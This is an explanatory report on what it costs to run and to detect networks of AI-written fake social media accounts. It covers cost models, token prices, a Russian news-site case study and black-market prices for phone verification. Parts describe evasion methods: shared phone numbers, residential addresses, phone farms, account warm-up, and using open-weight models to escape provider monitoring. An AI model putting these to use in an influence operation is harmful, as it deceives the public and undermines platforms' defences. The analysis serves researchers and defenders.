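# The Costs of Running and Detecting Coordinated Synthetic Accounts

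## What are coordinated synthetic accounts, and how can their costs be compared?

Coordinated synthetic accounts are social media accounts that one operator runs together but presents as unrelated people, with an AI model writing some or all of the posts. The operator may be a person, a company or a state agency. This kind of deception predates AI-written posts. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) describes a small network of automated Twitter accounts that smeared a candidate in a Massachusetts election in 2010. Language models, which generate text on request, have since made the posts very cheap to write. Whether they have also given operators an advantage over the social media platforms that must find and remove these accounts depends on each side's other costs.

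### The vocabulary

In a hypothetical example, a mining company wants a permit to dig near a small town and hires a public relations firm. One of the firm's employees opens a network of 100 accounts on a single platform, gives each the name, photograph and opinions of a fictional local resident, and uses them to praise the mine and argue with its critics.

All 100 are fake accounts, accounts that misstate who is behind them. Researchers often use several other terms for these interchangeably. For example, the survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) treats "bots" and "sybils" (a computer-security term for false identities under one controller) as synonyms. The terms originally had different meanings, and some of the differences affect cost.

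A bot is an account that software operates. Programmers have also used the word for chatbots, for hijacked computers that send spam and for the crawlers that index web pages. Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that the popular claim that bots produce more than half of web traffic includes crawlers and similar programs, so it reveals little about social media. *An Army of Me* (2017), a study of nine online discussion communities, defines a sockpuppet as an account whose controller has at least one other account. The word usually implies that a person types the posts. Among pairs of sockpuppets with the same controller, one account supported the other 30% of the time and attacked it 10% of the time, so two accounts that argue with each other may still have the same controller.

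If the employee types every post, the accounts praising the mine are sockpuppets but not bots. They become synthetic accounts if a language model writes some or all of what they post, because a synthetic account is one whose claimed person does not exist and whose posts come wholly or partly from an AI model. The employee may still choose the topics and approve the drafts. An AI agent takes over more of that work. It is a language model connected to software that lets it carry out tasks, such as opening accounts and posting, with little human direction. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, a "swarm" of agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a common goal in varied words and adjust to readers' reactions.

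The firm's campaign as a whole is an influence operation, which *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. Under this definition, the messages can be true. A campaign of accurate posts about the mine's safety record would qualify because it deceives readers about who is speaking.

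Platforms use a related term, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, for fake accounts that work together to mislead others about who is behind them. The term is Meta's, and its definition has changed. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) referred to groups of accounts and Pages that mislead people about who they are and what they are doing. Gleicher's *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) distinguished such networks from ordinary inauthentic behaviour by their strategic goal of manipulating public debate. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, has dropped that goal from the formal definition, which is now based on false identities and on methods for evading detection or appearing authentic, although Meta's security page still includes the goal. This change matters when counting takedowns over several years, because a network with purely commercial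 motives can meet the newer definition without meeting the older one.

### Who runs the networks

States are the best-known operators. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran American personas around the 2016 presidential election, cost about $1.25 million a month to run and had some 400 employees, according to Mukherjee, Schmitt and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*. A state may want to persuade an audience, stir up people who already agree, or distract everyone from an awkward story. The quality of each post hardly matters when the goal is distraction. Politicians also use fake personas at home. In 2020 Facebook suspended some that it linked to Brazilian lawmakers and to the then president, Jair Bolsonaro.

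Many of these clients buy the work from contractors. *Cheap Tricks*, a study by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) for the analysis firm Graphika, reports that Meta and the US Treasury have tied Doppelgänger, an operation that imitates the websites of real news outlets, to two Russian companies. Contractors depend on fees, so they need activity to show their clients, but it is harder for either side to check whether anyone changed their mind. Contractors' descriptions of their own products should also be treated with caution. *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*, published by The Regulatory Review, reports that leaked documents from the Chinese firm GoLaxy describe AI personas that profile their targets and adapt to them in real time. In late 2025, however, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence that a large, sophisticated campaign of that kind was in use.

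Scammers want money from victims, and one lucrative victim can pay for many accounts. Sellers of engagement supply likes, followers and comments to customers who want to look popular, so their accounts need to last only as long as the customer cares. According to the University of Cambridge, much of this trade relies on "SIM farms", banks of phone cards that mass-produce verified accounts for scammers and social bots. Fake engagement is sold openly enough that the NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, buys it from commercial services to test platforms' defences.

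### The cost of an account-day

Opening an account costs the operator *a*, which covers SMS verification (the platform sends a code to a phone number to confirm the new account), a profile picture and a few minutes of work. Running the account costs *g* per day for text, supervision and an internet connection that hides the accounts' common origin. An account lasts *D* days on average before the platform removes it or it loses its reach. *F* is the total of costs that do not grow with the number of accounts, such as software and planning.

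Suppose the public relations firm wants to keep one particular "resident" always active. Each time the platform removes the account, the employee opens a replacement and pays *a* again. Over 60 days with a survival time of 10 days, that takes six accounts on average, so the opening cost per day is *a* divided by *D*:

**cost per account-day = *a*/*D* + *g* + a share of *F***

The operation is worth running only if each day of a working account is worth more to the operator than it costs. A scammer can measure that value by the money it brings in, but a government ministry has no such measure and may continue for years at what a business would recognise as a loss.

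The formula treats its averages as independent, but they are not. Careful handling, for example, raises *g* and may also lengthen *D*. Platforms may also remove many accounts on the same day, in which case part of *F* is lost too. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) show in *Identity Amortization* that when one phone number verifies several accounts, the cost of each account includes only a fraction of the number's price, plus the cost of anything that account doesn't share. Using phone-verification prices from 2013 and 2014, they calculated that charging every account for its own number overstates the operator's provisioning cost by a factor of between 1.6 and 4.3. The *a* in the formula is therefore the cost after sharing, which may be well below the list price.

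The platform has different costs. It must screen every account, including genuine ones, and pay people to review the suspicious ones. When it removes a genuine user by mistake (a false positive), it has to handle the appeal and repair the damage, and it also bears the harm done by the fakes it misses. If the mine's chosen platform has ten million genuine users, its software must examine 10,000,100 accounts to find 100 fakes. Spending more on detection makes sense until another dollar prevents less than a dollar of harm, but a company will count only the harm that costs it money. Schroeder and colleagues observe that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that drive revenue. In that case, the platform profits from some of the fakes it misses.

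### A thousandfold fall in the price of text

In an illustrative case for the mining network, *a* is $2 and *D* is 10 days, so opening costs are $0.20 per account-day. Running costs other than text are $0.30, and the share of *F* is $0.10. The employee writes five posts a day, and all 100 accounts publish the same five. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, put the expected cost of a human-written post at $0.44. At that rate, the five posts cost $2.20 a day for the whole network, or $0.022 per account. The total cost is $0.622 per account-day.

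If the price of text then falls to a thousandth of its original level, an account-day costs $0.600, which saves the firm 3.5%. A further fall could save little more, because text was only 3.5% of the bill. Doubling the survival time to 20 days would save ten cents, more than four times as much as the fall in text prices. These figures are invented, apart from Musser's estimate, but the result does not depend on accounts being expensive. Min (2025), in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds*, reported verifications on sale from 8 cents. If *a* were that low, the saving from cheaper text would still be only about 5%.

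This result depends on the copying. If the employee had written 500 different posts a day, five for each account, text would have made up most of the cost, and the same fall in price would have cut the total by more than three quarters.

| Cost per account-day | Human text, copied to all accounts | Human text, original for each account | Text at a thousandth of the price, original for each account |
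|---|---|---|---|
| Opening (*a*/*D*) | $0.200 | $0.200 | $0.200 |
| Running costs other than text | $0.300 | $0.300 | $0.300 |
| Text | $0.022 | $2.200 | $0.002 |
| Share of *F* | $0.100 | $0.100 | $0.100 |
| **Total** | **$0.622** | **$2.800** | **$0.602** |

An operator on a budget would have chosen the first column, and many did. Investigators have often discovered networks through identical wording, which they call "copypasta". With cheap text, the firm can move to the last column and get 500 original posts for 22 cents a day, a tenth of what five used to cost. Its total bill hardly changes, but the posts no longer repeat. If the accounts last longer as a result, the benefit appears in *D*, which a comparison of writing costs would not include.

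### Four meanings of "asymmetry"

People who call this contest asymmetric may be comparing different things. Some compare **the cost of a post with the cost of checking it**. The firm paid 22 cents for the 500 posts, while a moderator earning $15 an hour who spent half a minute on each would cost $62.50. Cheap text changes this ratio more than it changes any other, but the ratio matters only to a platform that has people judge posts one at a time.

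If a platform removes accounts instead, the comparison is between the cost of an account and the cost of removing one. A larger network can then be a disadvantage for the operator, because Meta, for example, takes down each network as a whole. Suppose an investigation costs $1,000. If it removes the mine's 100 accounts, each removal costs $10, five times the $2 price of a replacement. If it removes a network of 1,000 accounts, each removal costs $1, half the price of a replacement.

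**The cost per unit of influence** is total spending divided by the change in what people believe or do. That change can be close to zero. In the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and Schroeder and colleagues cite research that detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Cheaper accounts reliably buy more influence only in systems where influence depends on the number of accounts, such as online polls. Maleki and colleagues distinguish these from systems in which influence depends on some other resource.

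Costs also differ in who bears them. Losing an account costs an operator $2. A real resident whom the platform mistakes for one of the mine's puppets loses her say in a local dispute, perhaps until after the vote. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* that fact-checkers, journalists and platforms may end up paying to counter harms that AI companies' products make possible.

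### The claim and the objection

Goldstein and colleagues raised this concern early, in a January 2023 report by OpenAI, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Stanford Internet Observatory. The report built on an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts. They expected language models to attract more operators, give firms for hire an advantage, make large campaigns easier and make propaganda harder to discover, since a model can produce new wording every time.

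In Goldstein and colleagues' cost argument, *p* is the share of a model's outputs that an operator can use. Somebody must therefore review 1/*p* outputs, on average, to get one usable post. If the model costs almost nothing to run, it is cheaper than a human author whenever a person can review posts more than 1/*p* times as fast as they can write them. For example, if one output in five is usable, the person must be able to review more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. This inequality covers only the cost of content, and they listed the means of distributing posts as a separate requirement. They did not argue that the advantage would be permanent, and they thought that several countermeasures together might make an important difference.

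The claim to be tested is the stronger one that cheap generation permanently favours the operators. The case for it depends on *g* and *D* at least as much as on the price of a post. Schroeder and colleagues foresee agents that vary their faces, slang and posting rhythms enough to escape detectors that look for similarity. They also expect these agents to need so little supervision that one operator could run thousands of personas. But they describe detection and evasion as a persistent arms race, which is a weaker claim than saying that one side has won.

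Kapoor and Narayanan take the opposing view, that text was never the main constraint. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that getting misinformation into people's feeds costs far more than creating it, and that generative AI does not lower that cost. Schneier's *Political Disinformation and AI* also calls distribution the hard part, because a propagandist needs accounts to post from and more accounts to boost the posts, and platforms keep removing them. Even Musser, who studies the savings on content, acknowledges that maintaining the accounts may cost some operations more than producing the content. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, also for the Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 recorded uses of AI in politics after the 2024 elections. Half involved no intent to deceive, and an equivalent of each of the others could have been made without AI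 for a few hundred dollars at most. However, most of the examples they discuss are single images, recordings and videos, so the findings apply only indirectly to networks of accounts that must post all day.

Both camps can accept the same price for a post and still disagree about whether software that writes convincingly can also open accounts cheaply, keep them running and find them an audience. For the advantage to hold "permanently", it would also have to survive changes in what platforms check or charge for.

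## How much does a language model save the operator?

Musser's 2023 analysis, the source of the $0.44 price for a human-written post, compares having people write short posts with having a language model draft them for people to review.

### What human propagandists earn

The cost of a human-written post is the hourly wage, *w*, divided by the number of posts written per hour, *L*. Public evidence on both is thin and almost entirely Russian. Job advertisements from the Internet Research Agency in 2014 and 2015 implied pay of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour. In 2022 Cyber Front Z, an apparently related operation, offered a reporter for the St Petersburg outlet Fontanka a job at $1.41 to $2.78 an hour. Its quota was 200 comments per shift, or 20 to 25 an hour, whereas agency staff running Twitter accounts in 2014 had to write only five or six tweets an hour. The pay ranges are wide because the rouble's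 value swung sharply and Musser had to guess how many hours people worked.

Musser varied *w* from $1.41 to $9.53 and *L* from 5 to 25, drawing 10,000 random combinations (Monte Carlo sampling). The cost of a post ranged from $0.06 to $1.91 and averaged $0.44.

This method treats wages and quotas as unrelated, although the lowest wages in the evidence came with the highest quota. At Cyber Front Z's rates, a comment cost between 6 and 14 cents. For the agency's Twitter staff, an estimated average wage of $3.62 to $5.44 implies a cost of 58 cents to $1.09 per tweet. The $0.44 average therefore falls between the costs of two quite different businesses, and an operator who already pays Cyber Front Z's rates has much less to save.

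### The break-even point

To Goldstein and colleagues' inequality, in which *p* is the share of drafts that are usable, Musser adds the price of generating one draft, *IC*. If people review drafts *α* times as fast as they write posts, the model is cheaper when

(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) / *p* < *w*/*L*

The bracket is the cost of one draft: some of a reviewer's time plus the model's fee. Dividing by *p* spreads the cost of rejected drafts over the usable ones. Rearranging gives the lowest reliability at which the model pays:

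*p* > 1/*α* + *IC* × *L*/*w*

Musser took the range for *α*, 2 to 10, from studies of programmers using code-completion tools because he found no measurements of propagandists reviewing drafts. For *IC*, he assumed posts of about 40 tokens (a token averages roughly three quarters of an English word). GPT-4 cost $60 per million tokens at the time, or $0.0024 per post. Musser extended the range to $0.024 to allow for operators who run a model on their own hardware.

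Over these ranges 1/*α* averages 0.20 and the second term about 0.04, so the break-even reliability is roughly 25%. In 95% of the draws it fell between 12% and 51%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from *α*. The price of the model hardly matters, because free tokens would lower the break-even reliability only from about 25% to 20%.

A model that produces usable posts 75% of the time cuts content costs by about two thirds. Over a campaign of ten million posts, the expected saving is $3 million, with a 95% range from $430,000 to $9.4 million. A campaign of that size is large but realistic. In partial disclosures up to 2021, Twitter attributed more than ten million inauthentic tweets each to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The 75% figure is an assumption. To support high reliability, Musser cites an experiment in which GPT-3 kept to the intended thesis in 16 of 18 propaganda articles, though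 that is a low bar.

### Monitoring, and the option of a private model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close the operator's account. Musser assumed that each detection costs the operator between half an hour and two hours of an employee's time, or $6.84 on average. If human writers are the only alternative, a detection rate below 0.1% per draft makes little difference. At about 4% per draft, an operator with a 75% reliable model would save nothing by using it instead of human writers. In a summary for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Musser acknowledges that detection rates high enough to cancel the saving would be extremely hard to achieve.

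An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately, makes monitoring far less effective. The operator will put up with detections only until switching becomes cheaper, so the most that monitoring can add is the difference in cost between the two models. Suppose both models are more than 50% reliable and the open one performs 90% as well as the monitored one. Perfectly adequate monitoring then adds less than $250,000 to a ten-million-post campaign, and a detection rate of about 0.2% per draft is enough to make the operator switch. (Musser elsewhere gives $740,000 for a 75% reliable model against a 70% reliable open one. That figure is hard to reconcile with the analysis's own inequality, which gives about $100,000 at the average values.)

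According to Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), an open-weight model was the best buy at only 3% of budgets in October 2026, down from 41% in June. A wider price-performance gap between closed and open models raises the maximum that monitoring can cost an operator. But Village scores general capability, and a short partisan comment requires little of it. If all of a monitored model's drafts were usable and 95% of an open model's were, that maximum would be under $50,000 for ten million posts. These figures don't measure how often AI companies catch and ban operators.

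Musser also asked when an operator should pay for its own model. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular task, cost about $600. Compared with using an equally reliable commercial model with a 0.1% detection rate, fine-tuning pays off after roughly 130,000 drafts. If training a model from scratch cost $4.6 million, an estimate for GPT-3, a perfectly reliable model would become cheaper than a fine-tuned one that is 85% reliable only after about 410 million drafts. Researchers have estimated that Chinese government staff fabricate 448 million comments a year, but many separate offices write them, and no single office would recoup the investment.

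The threshold drops to 10.7 million posts if the new model needs no human involvement and the alternative is human writers. Operators are unlikely to build their own model in 2026, because they can download a capable one instead.

### A thousand accounts at late-2026 prices

Token prices have fallen steeply since Musser's analysis. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the output price of its cheapest current model by about 80%, to $1.20 per million tokens (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). Two months later its successor, GPT-6 Luna, launched at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*, 2026). Anthropic's price page for *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists the same rates for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. At these rates, output tokens cost 1/120 of what GPT-4's did in Musser's calculation.

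An operator with 1,000 accounts that each post ten short messages a day would need 10,000 messages daily. The estimates below use Musser's wages, unadjusted for inflation, and exclude the cost of the accounts.

Human writers cost $4,400 a day at $0.44 per message. That pays for about 800 hours of work at Musser's average wage, or 100 people working eight-hour shifts.

**A commercial model with human review.** Each draft uses 1,000 input tokens, for the persona's description, the instructions and the conversation it is joining, and 300 output tokens. Only 40 or 50 of the output tokens are the message, and the rest are the model's reasoning. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026) notes that users of that model cannot switch the reasoning off. A draft costs $0.00025. If three quarters of drafts are usable, the operator needs 13,333 a day, which cost about $3 to generate. Reviewing a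 draft takes a fifth as long as writing one, so review costs $0.088 per draft, or $1,173 a day.

An operator who uses an open-weight model without review posts every draft, good or bad. *Precios API modelos chinos IA 2026* (Blanco, 2026) lists an output price of $0.28 per million tokens for the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash, rising to $1.32 at peak hours. Inferse's *Open-Weight Models in 2026* lists an input price of $0.14 for MiMo-V2.5, another open-weight model, which is a reasonable assumption here. At these prices, the 10,000 messages cost just over $2 a day, or just over $5 at peak rates. These prices are for models on someone else's servers, where the host could still monitor the operator. Private hardware might cost more, but Musser's tenfold allowance would raise the bill only to about $22 a day.

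**Agents that also operate the browser.** The model can also find a conversation, open it, type the reply and check that it appeared. Suppose this takes ten steps per message, each with its own request to the model. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists about 6,600 tokens per request for the browser tool's instructions and about 2,500 for an average web page. With the persona's description and a record of earlier steps added, 20,000 input tokens per step is plausible, and output stays at 300 tokens. The network then makes 100,000 requests a day, which cost $215 at Haiku 5.5's rates. Anthropic's mid-priced model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, costs 20 times as much per token, so the same work would cost $4,300 a day.

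The last column of the table adds $0.50 per account-day for opening and running the accounts. This is the invented figure from the mining example, excluding that example's fixed costs.

| Method | Model fees per day | Wages per day | Cost per account-day | Share of total if other costs are $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | none | $4,400 | $4.40 | 90% |
| Commercial model, human review | $3 | $1,173 | $1.18 | 70% |
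| Open-weight model, no review | $2 | none | $0.002 | 0.4% |
| Browser agents, cheap model | $215 | none | $0.22 | 30% |
| Browser agents, mid-priced model | $4,300 | none | $4.30 | 90% |

With human review, wages still make up more than 99% of the cost of content, so further cuts in token prices would save the operator almost nothing. Cutting review time to ten seconds per draft, from nearly a minute in the calculation, would save a lot, reducing the reviewers' wages to about $200 a day. Dropping review altogether would save the most and leave the accounts as the main cost, as in the mining example.

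Nearly all of the $215 for agents pays for the model to process tool instructions and web pages at every step, while the messages themselves account for about 20 cents. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the number of steps, and it doubles if a reply takes twenty. It would fall by more than half if three quarters of the input repeated from one step to the next and qualified for Anthropic's 90% discount on stored text. Errors would raise the cost. *Claude Haiku 5.5 vs Sonnet 5.5 vs Opus 5.5* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 scores 72.4% on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer. If agents failed at posting as often as Haiku 5.5 fails on that test, and had to start again, the bill would approach $300.

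An operator who needs the mid-priced model for reliable results pays about as much, before discounts, as they would for human writers at Russian wages. However, agents replace some of the supervision included in the $0.50, and the human writers' quotas presumably also covered finding conversations and posting in them. The platforms' takedown reports may show whether real campaigns run this way.

### A Russian site before and after AI

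These are calculations, and operators rarely publish their financial records. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a field test. It studied DC Weekly, a supposedly American news site with invented journalists that belonged to a Russian influence operation.

Until September 2023 the site's operators copied articles word for word from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and RT, sometimes replacing the original outlet's name with their own. On 20 September they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers dated the change to that day because one of its articles included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it. They had collected a nearly complete record of the site before the BBC exposed it, and compared 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

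After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during the busier part of the earlier period. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so comparing against those months would have exaggerated the effect.

The subjects changed too. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after the researchers controlled for coverage of Ukraine and Israel. They also report greater topic diversity, based on a rise in average entropy (a measure of how evenly text is spread across topics) from 0.29 to 0.45. But they averaged the entropy of individual articles, which shows that a typical article mixed more topics and is weaker evidence that the site as a whole covered more of them. The wider choice of source outlets is better evidence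 for that.

To test persuasion, Wack and colleagues showed American adults ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and analyzed responses from 880 of them. They measured how far readers agreed with an article's main claim, largely following an earlier experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* Articles from both periods increased agreement. The older ones increased it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

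The study covers one site with no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that other things inside the operation may have changed at the same time. They also had no information about the operation's costs. News articles differ from the short posts of a fake account. A real site also has to find readers, while survey participants read what they are given.

DC Weekly also doesn't fit well with the idea that AI saves money on writers, because its operators had been copying articles, which costs almost nothing. AI let them publish more articles, with original wording and whatever slant they wanted on any outlet's story. Musser notes that the analysis leaves out such improvements in quality. The disinformation researchers Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein discuss them in the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, contrasting the misused slang and copied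 material of older fake accounts with text that AI can tailor to a particular community.

### The work that remains

DC Weekly's operators used a language model for some editing as well as writing. Notes accidentally left in published articles show that the model scored source stories for importance, apparently to help choose which ones to run. One story about alleged abuses at the US tax authority received a 75. The notes also suggest that nobody checked every article before publication. Musser describes the same lapse on Twitter, where networks of accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message. Skipping review saves most of the remaining wages, but it leaves mistakes that identify the network.

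People still had to decide what the operation was for. Someone at DC Weekly told the model to favour Republicans and be cynical about NATO. The rewritten news was mainly a backdrop for more than a dozen invented stories, which Wack and colleagues describe as carefully crafted. One of them, a false claim that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, reached members of the US Congress. Publishing 2.4 times as many background articles did not necessarily make such stories easier to devise or place.

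Older staffing figures from the Internet Research Agency also suggest that most of its payroll went to work other than writing. Its 400 employees produced almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at the height of the 2016 campaign, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is two or three pieces per person per week, compared with the 5 to 25 posts an hour in Musser's calculation, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of work, since the weekly figure includes blogs and memes.

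A contractor must also win clients, agree on a target, fix whatever breaks and show that it did the work. Neither Musser nor Wack and colleagues estimate what these tasks cost. A language model can draft a client report, but at Musser's average wage one full-time employee costs $44 a day, about 20 times as much as generating all 10,000 messages without review. Some organisations may not want the savings. Musser speculates that a government department whose standing depends on its headcount would have a reason to keep its writers.

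Commercial firms have stronger reasons to cut costs. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with people in Taiwan and India who create propaganda or defend against it, found that using AI to work more efficiently was more important than using it to make deceptive deepfakes. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea, says in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer these services. If those firms compete on price, much of the saving on writers will go to their clients.

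## What does it cost to open a fake account and keep it alive?

An operator who uses no human writers or reviewers spends almost all of their money on the accounts themselves. The figures in the mining example are invented, but market prices exist for some of the items behind them, and NATO StratCom's annual experiment gives a rough idea of how long accounts last.

### What an account needs besides text

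A platform cannot see who is registering, but it can ask for things that a real person already has and that the mining firm would have to obtain 100 times.

The most common requirement for opening an account is a phone number. Most people have only one or two, and another costs money and, in some countries, requires photo ID. But Trend Micro, in *Can You Rely on OTPs?*, notes that registering requires access to the phone only once, to read the code. A seller can pass on the code and reuse the number elsewhere. Some websites even publish the messages that arrive at disposable numbers. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that nearly 80% of such messages contained a one-time code, and that the use of these numbers for fake accounts had grown from thousands of messages a year in 2018 to millions. Some customers only want privacy. According to *The new threat from Russia and China is in your mobile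 phone* (2026), Britons use temporary numbers from Russian and Chinese firms for shopping and dating sites.

A platform can also confirm an email address, but this is a weak check because email accounts are easy to fake. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, obtained 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost 4.7 cents on average, compared with 3.0 cents for accounts without one. That 1.7-cent difference was more than the price of an email account alone, which sold for about half a cent.

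Platforms also check the internet address an account is registered from. Many registrations from one address suggest a single operator, and an address in a data centre suggests software. Home connections are harder to block because real customers use them too. The Twitter sellers registered 79% of their accounts from unique addresses, and the best-equipped had around 20,000 available on a given day. More recently, Krebs on Security's *Who Benefited from the Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets?* described a trade in addresses that runs partly through a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) and partly through address blocks at large American internet providers.

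Websites and apps can also record details of the device, so 100 accounts on one phone are conspicuous. Some operators therefore use "phone farms", large collections of centrally controlled phones. Antipov (2026) reports in *Скам как стартап по подписке* that fraudsters can rent a complete cloud-based setup for $3,000 a month. If such a service supported 1,000 accounts, which is a guess, it would add 10 cents a day to the cost of each account.

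An operator can also pay real people to register accounts. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who bought 2,290 YouTube accounts from freelance workers for about $252, or 11 cents each. The client refused accounts for which YouTube had requested phone verification. These accounts would be hard to catch with detection methods that look for a common creator, since many different people made them.

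An account's history is harder to buy quickly. Writing as a Google engineer, Hearn said in *registration for youtube, gmail over Tor* (2012) that the company examined young accounts more closely and treated them more aggressively than established ones. Platforms are reluctant to disable an older account on weak evidence because it is more likely to belong to a genuine user. Sellers responded by letting accounts age before selling them. Accounts in the Twitter study were a median of 31 days old when sold, and Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of those that stayed dormant. Hearn thought that buying aged accounts did not work, at least at Google. A more laborious method is account warm-up, in which the operator uses a new account for ordinary-looking activity for days or weeks before using it in the campaign.

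Followers give an account an audience and make it look established. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language wholesaler that separately sells new TikTok accounts, accounts with 1,000 followers, and accounts that have already passed an identity check.

### A year of prices for phone verification

Phone verification has the best price data of all these inputs. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of an SMS verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

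The researchers identified 17 vendors and considered the ten with the most web traffic. They preferred vendors that sold verifications of similar quality and published prices and stock in a form software could collect. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* says the index uses four vendors at any one time, but COTSI's *Methodology* refers to five. Averages are weighted by stock, so a large supply of cheap phone numbers lowers them.

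The published analysis covers 25 July 2024 to 27 July 2025.

| Country | Average price of one verification | Platform | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| | | Meta | $0.08 |

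The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. These prices protect Japanese users less than they might seem to, because an operator can verify a Facebook account with a Russian number and use it to post about Japan, and few readers would notice. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a persona on those apps needs a number from the right country. In Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025), Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, suggested that prices for the messaging apps may also be higher because the apps vet new users more strictly. An American number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X.

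These are asking prices for a verification code, which doesn't guarantee an account. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but they often carry data that identifies them as a business service's, and many platforms now block them. Numbers on physical SIM cards look like any other customer's. If a buyer had to pay for failures, an 8-cent verification would cost 38 cents per success with the first vendor and at most 9 cents with the second.

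Prices for obscure platforms should be treated with caution too, because one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the card's cost from popular platforms such as Facebook and Telegram, and whatever they earn from the rest is extra profit. The market has also changed since the study. *The SMS-Activate Shutdown*, a post by another vendor, reports that one of the four services behind the index closed without notice on 22 December 2025, eleven days after the paper appeared.

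### Prices before elections

Dek and colleagues also examined prices on eight platforms during the 30 days before 61 national elections. The price of a verification rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. They found no such link on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Their explanation is that influence operations need local numbers for the messaging apps, which raises demand in the country about to vote, but can use numbers from anywhere on Facebook.

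The explanation fits the pattern, but the prices don't show who is buying. Scammers, legitimate campaigners and people who want to discuss politics anonymously may all want more phone numbers before an election. Prices could also rise because supply shrank, for example if WhatsApp tightened its checks or a government acted against sellers. And because the researchers tested eight platforms, a rise on two of them is weaker evidence than if they had named those two in advance.

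An operation can also be under way when prices are flat. The researchers note that state agencies often have their own infrastructure, so they may never buy accounts on this market. For buyers, a 15% rise adds about 15 cents to the price of a WhatsApp account, which is too little to deter anyone.

### What a black-market price measures

A platform doesn't know how many fake accounts it has missed, but their market price offers some outside evidence of how well its checks work. Competing sellers cannot charge much more than it costs them to get an account past those checks, so the price should rise when the checks get stronger and fall when sellers find a new way around them.

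*Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, tracked 14 sellers of phone-verified Google accounts in 2013 and 2014. The accounts cost between $85 and $500 per thousand, but prices across the market fell by 30% to 40% after sellers found that they could get phone numbers in bulk from free internet telephone services. For a time, sellers could verify 25 accounts for each CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from software) they solved. This method accounted for 60% to 80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled between October 2013 and January 2014. In January, Google blocked some of these numbers and limited others to one account each, and prices returned to their earlier level. The researchers recommended watching prices as an early warning of failing defences.

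The price of a fake account depends on the cheapest way to get past a platform's check, which may cost far less than the platform intended. Maleki and colleagues calculate that an account with its own phone number would have cost a seller at least 14.6 cents at the time. The cheapest accounts sold for 8.5 cents, so sellers must have shared numbers between accounts or used a cheaper source.

Advertised prices are also a poor guide to what happens after the sale. During the earlier Twitter study, the company disabled 95% of the accounts that the 27 sellers had registered. Immediately afterwards, 90% of newly purchased accounts arrived already suspended, yet advertised prices hardly moved. At the median price of 4 cents, the cost of a working account rose tenfold, to about 40 cents.

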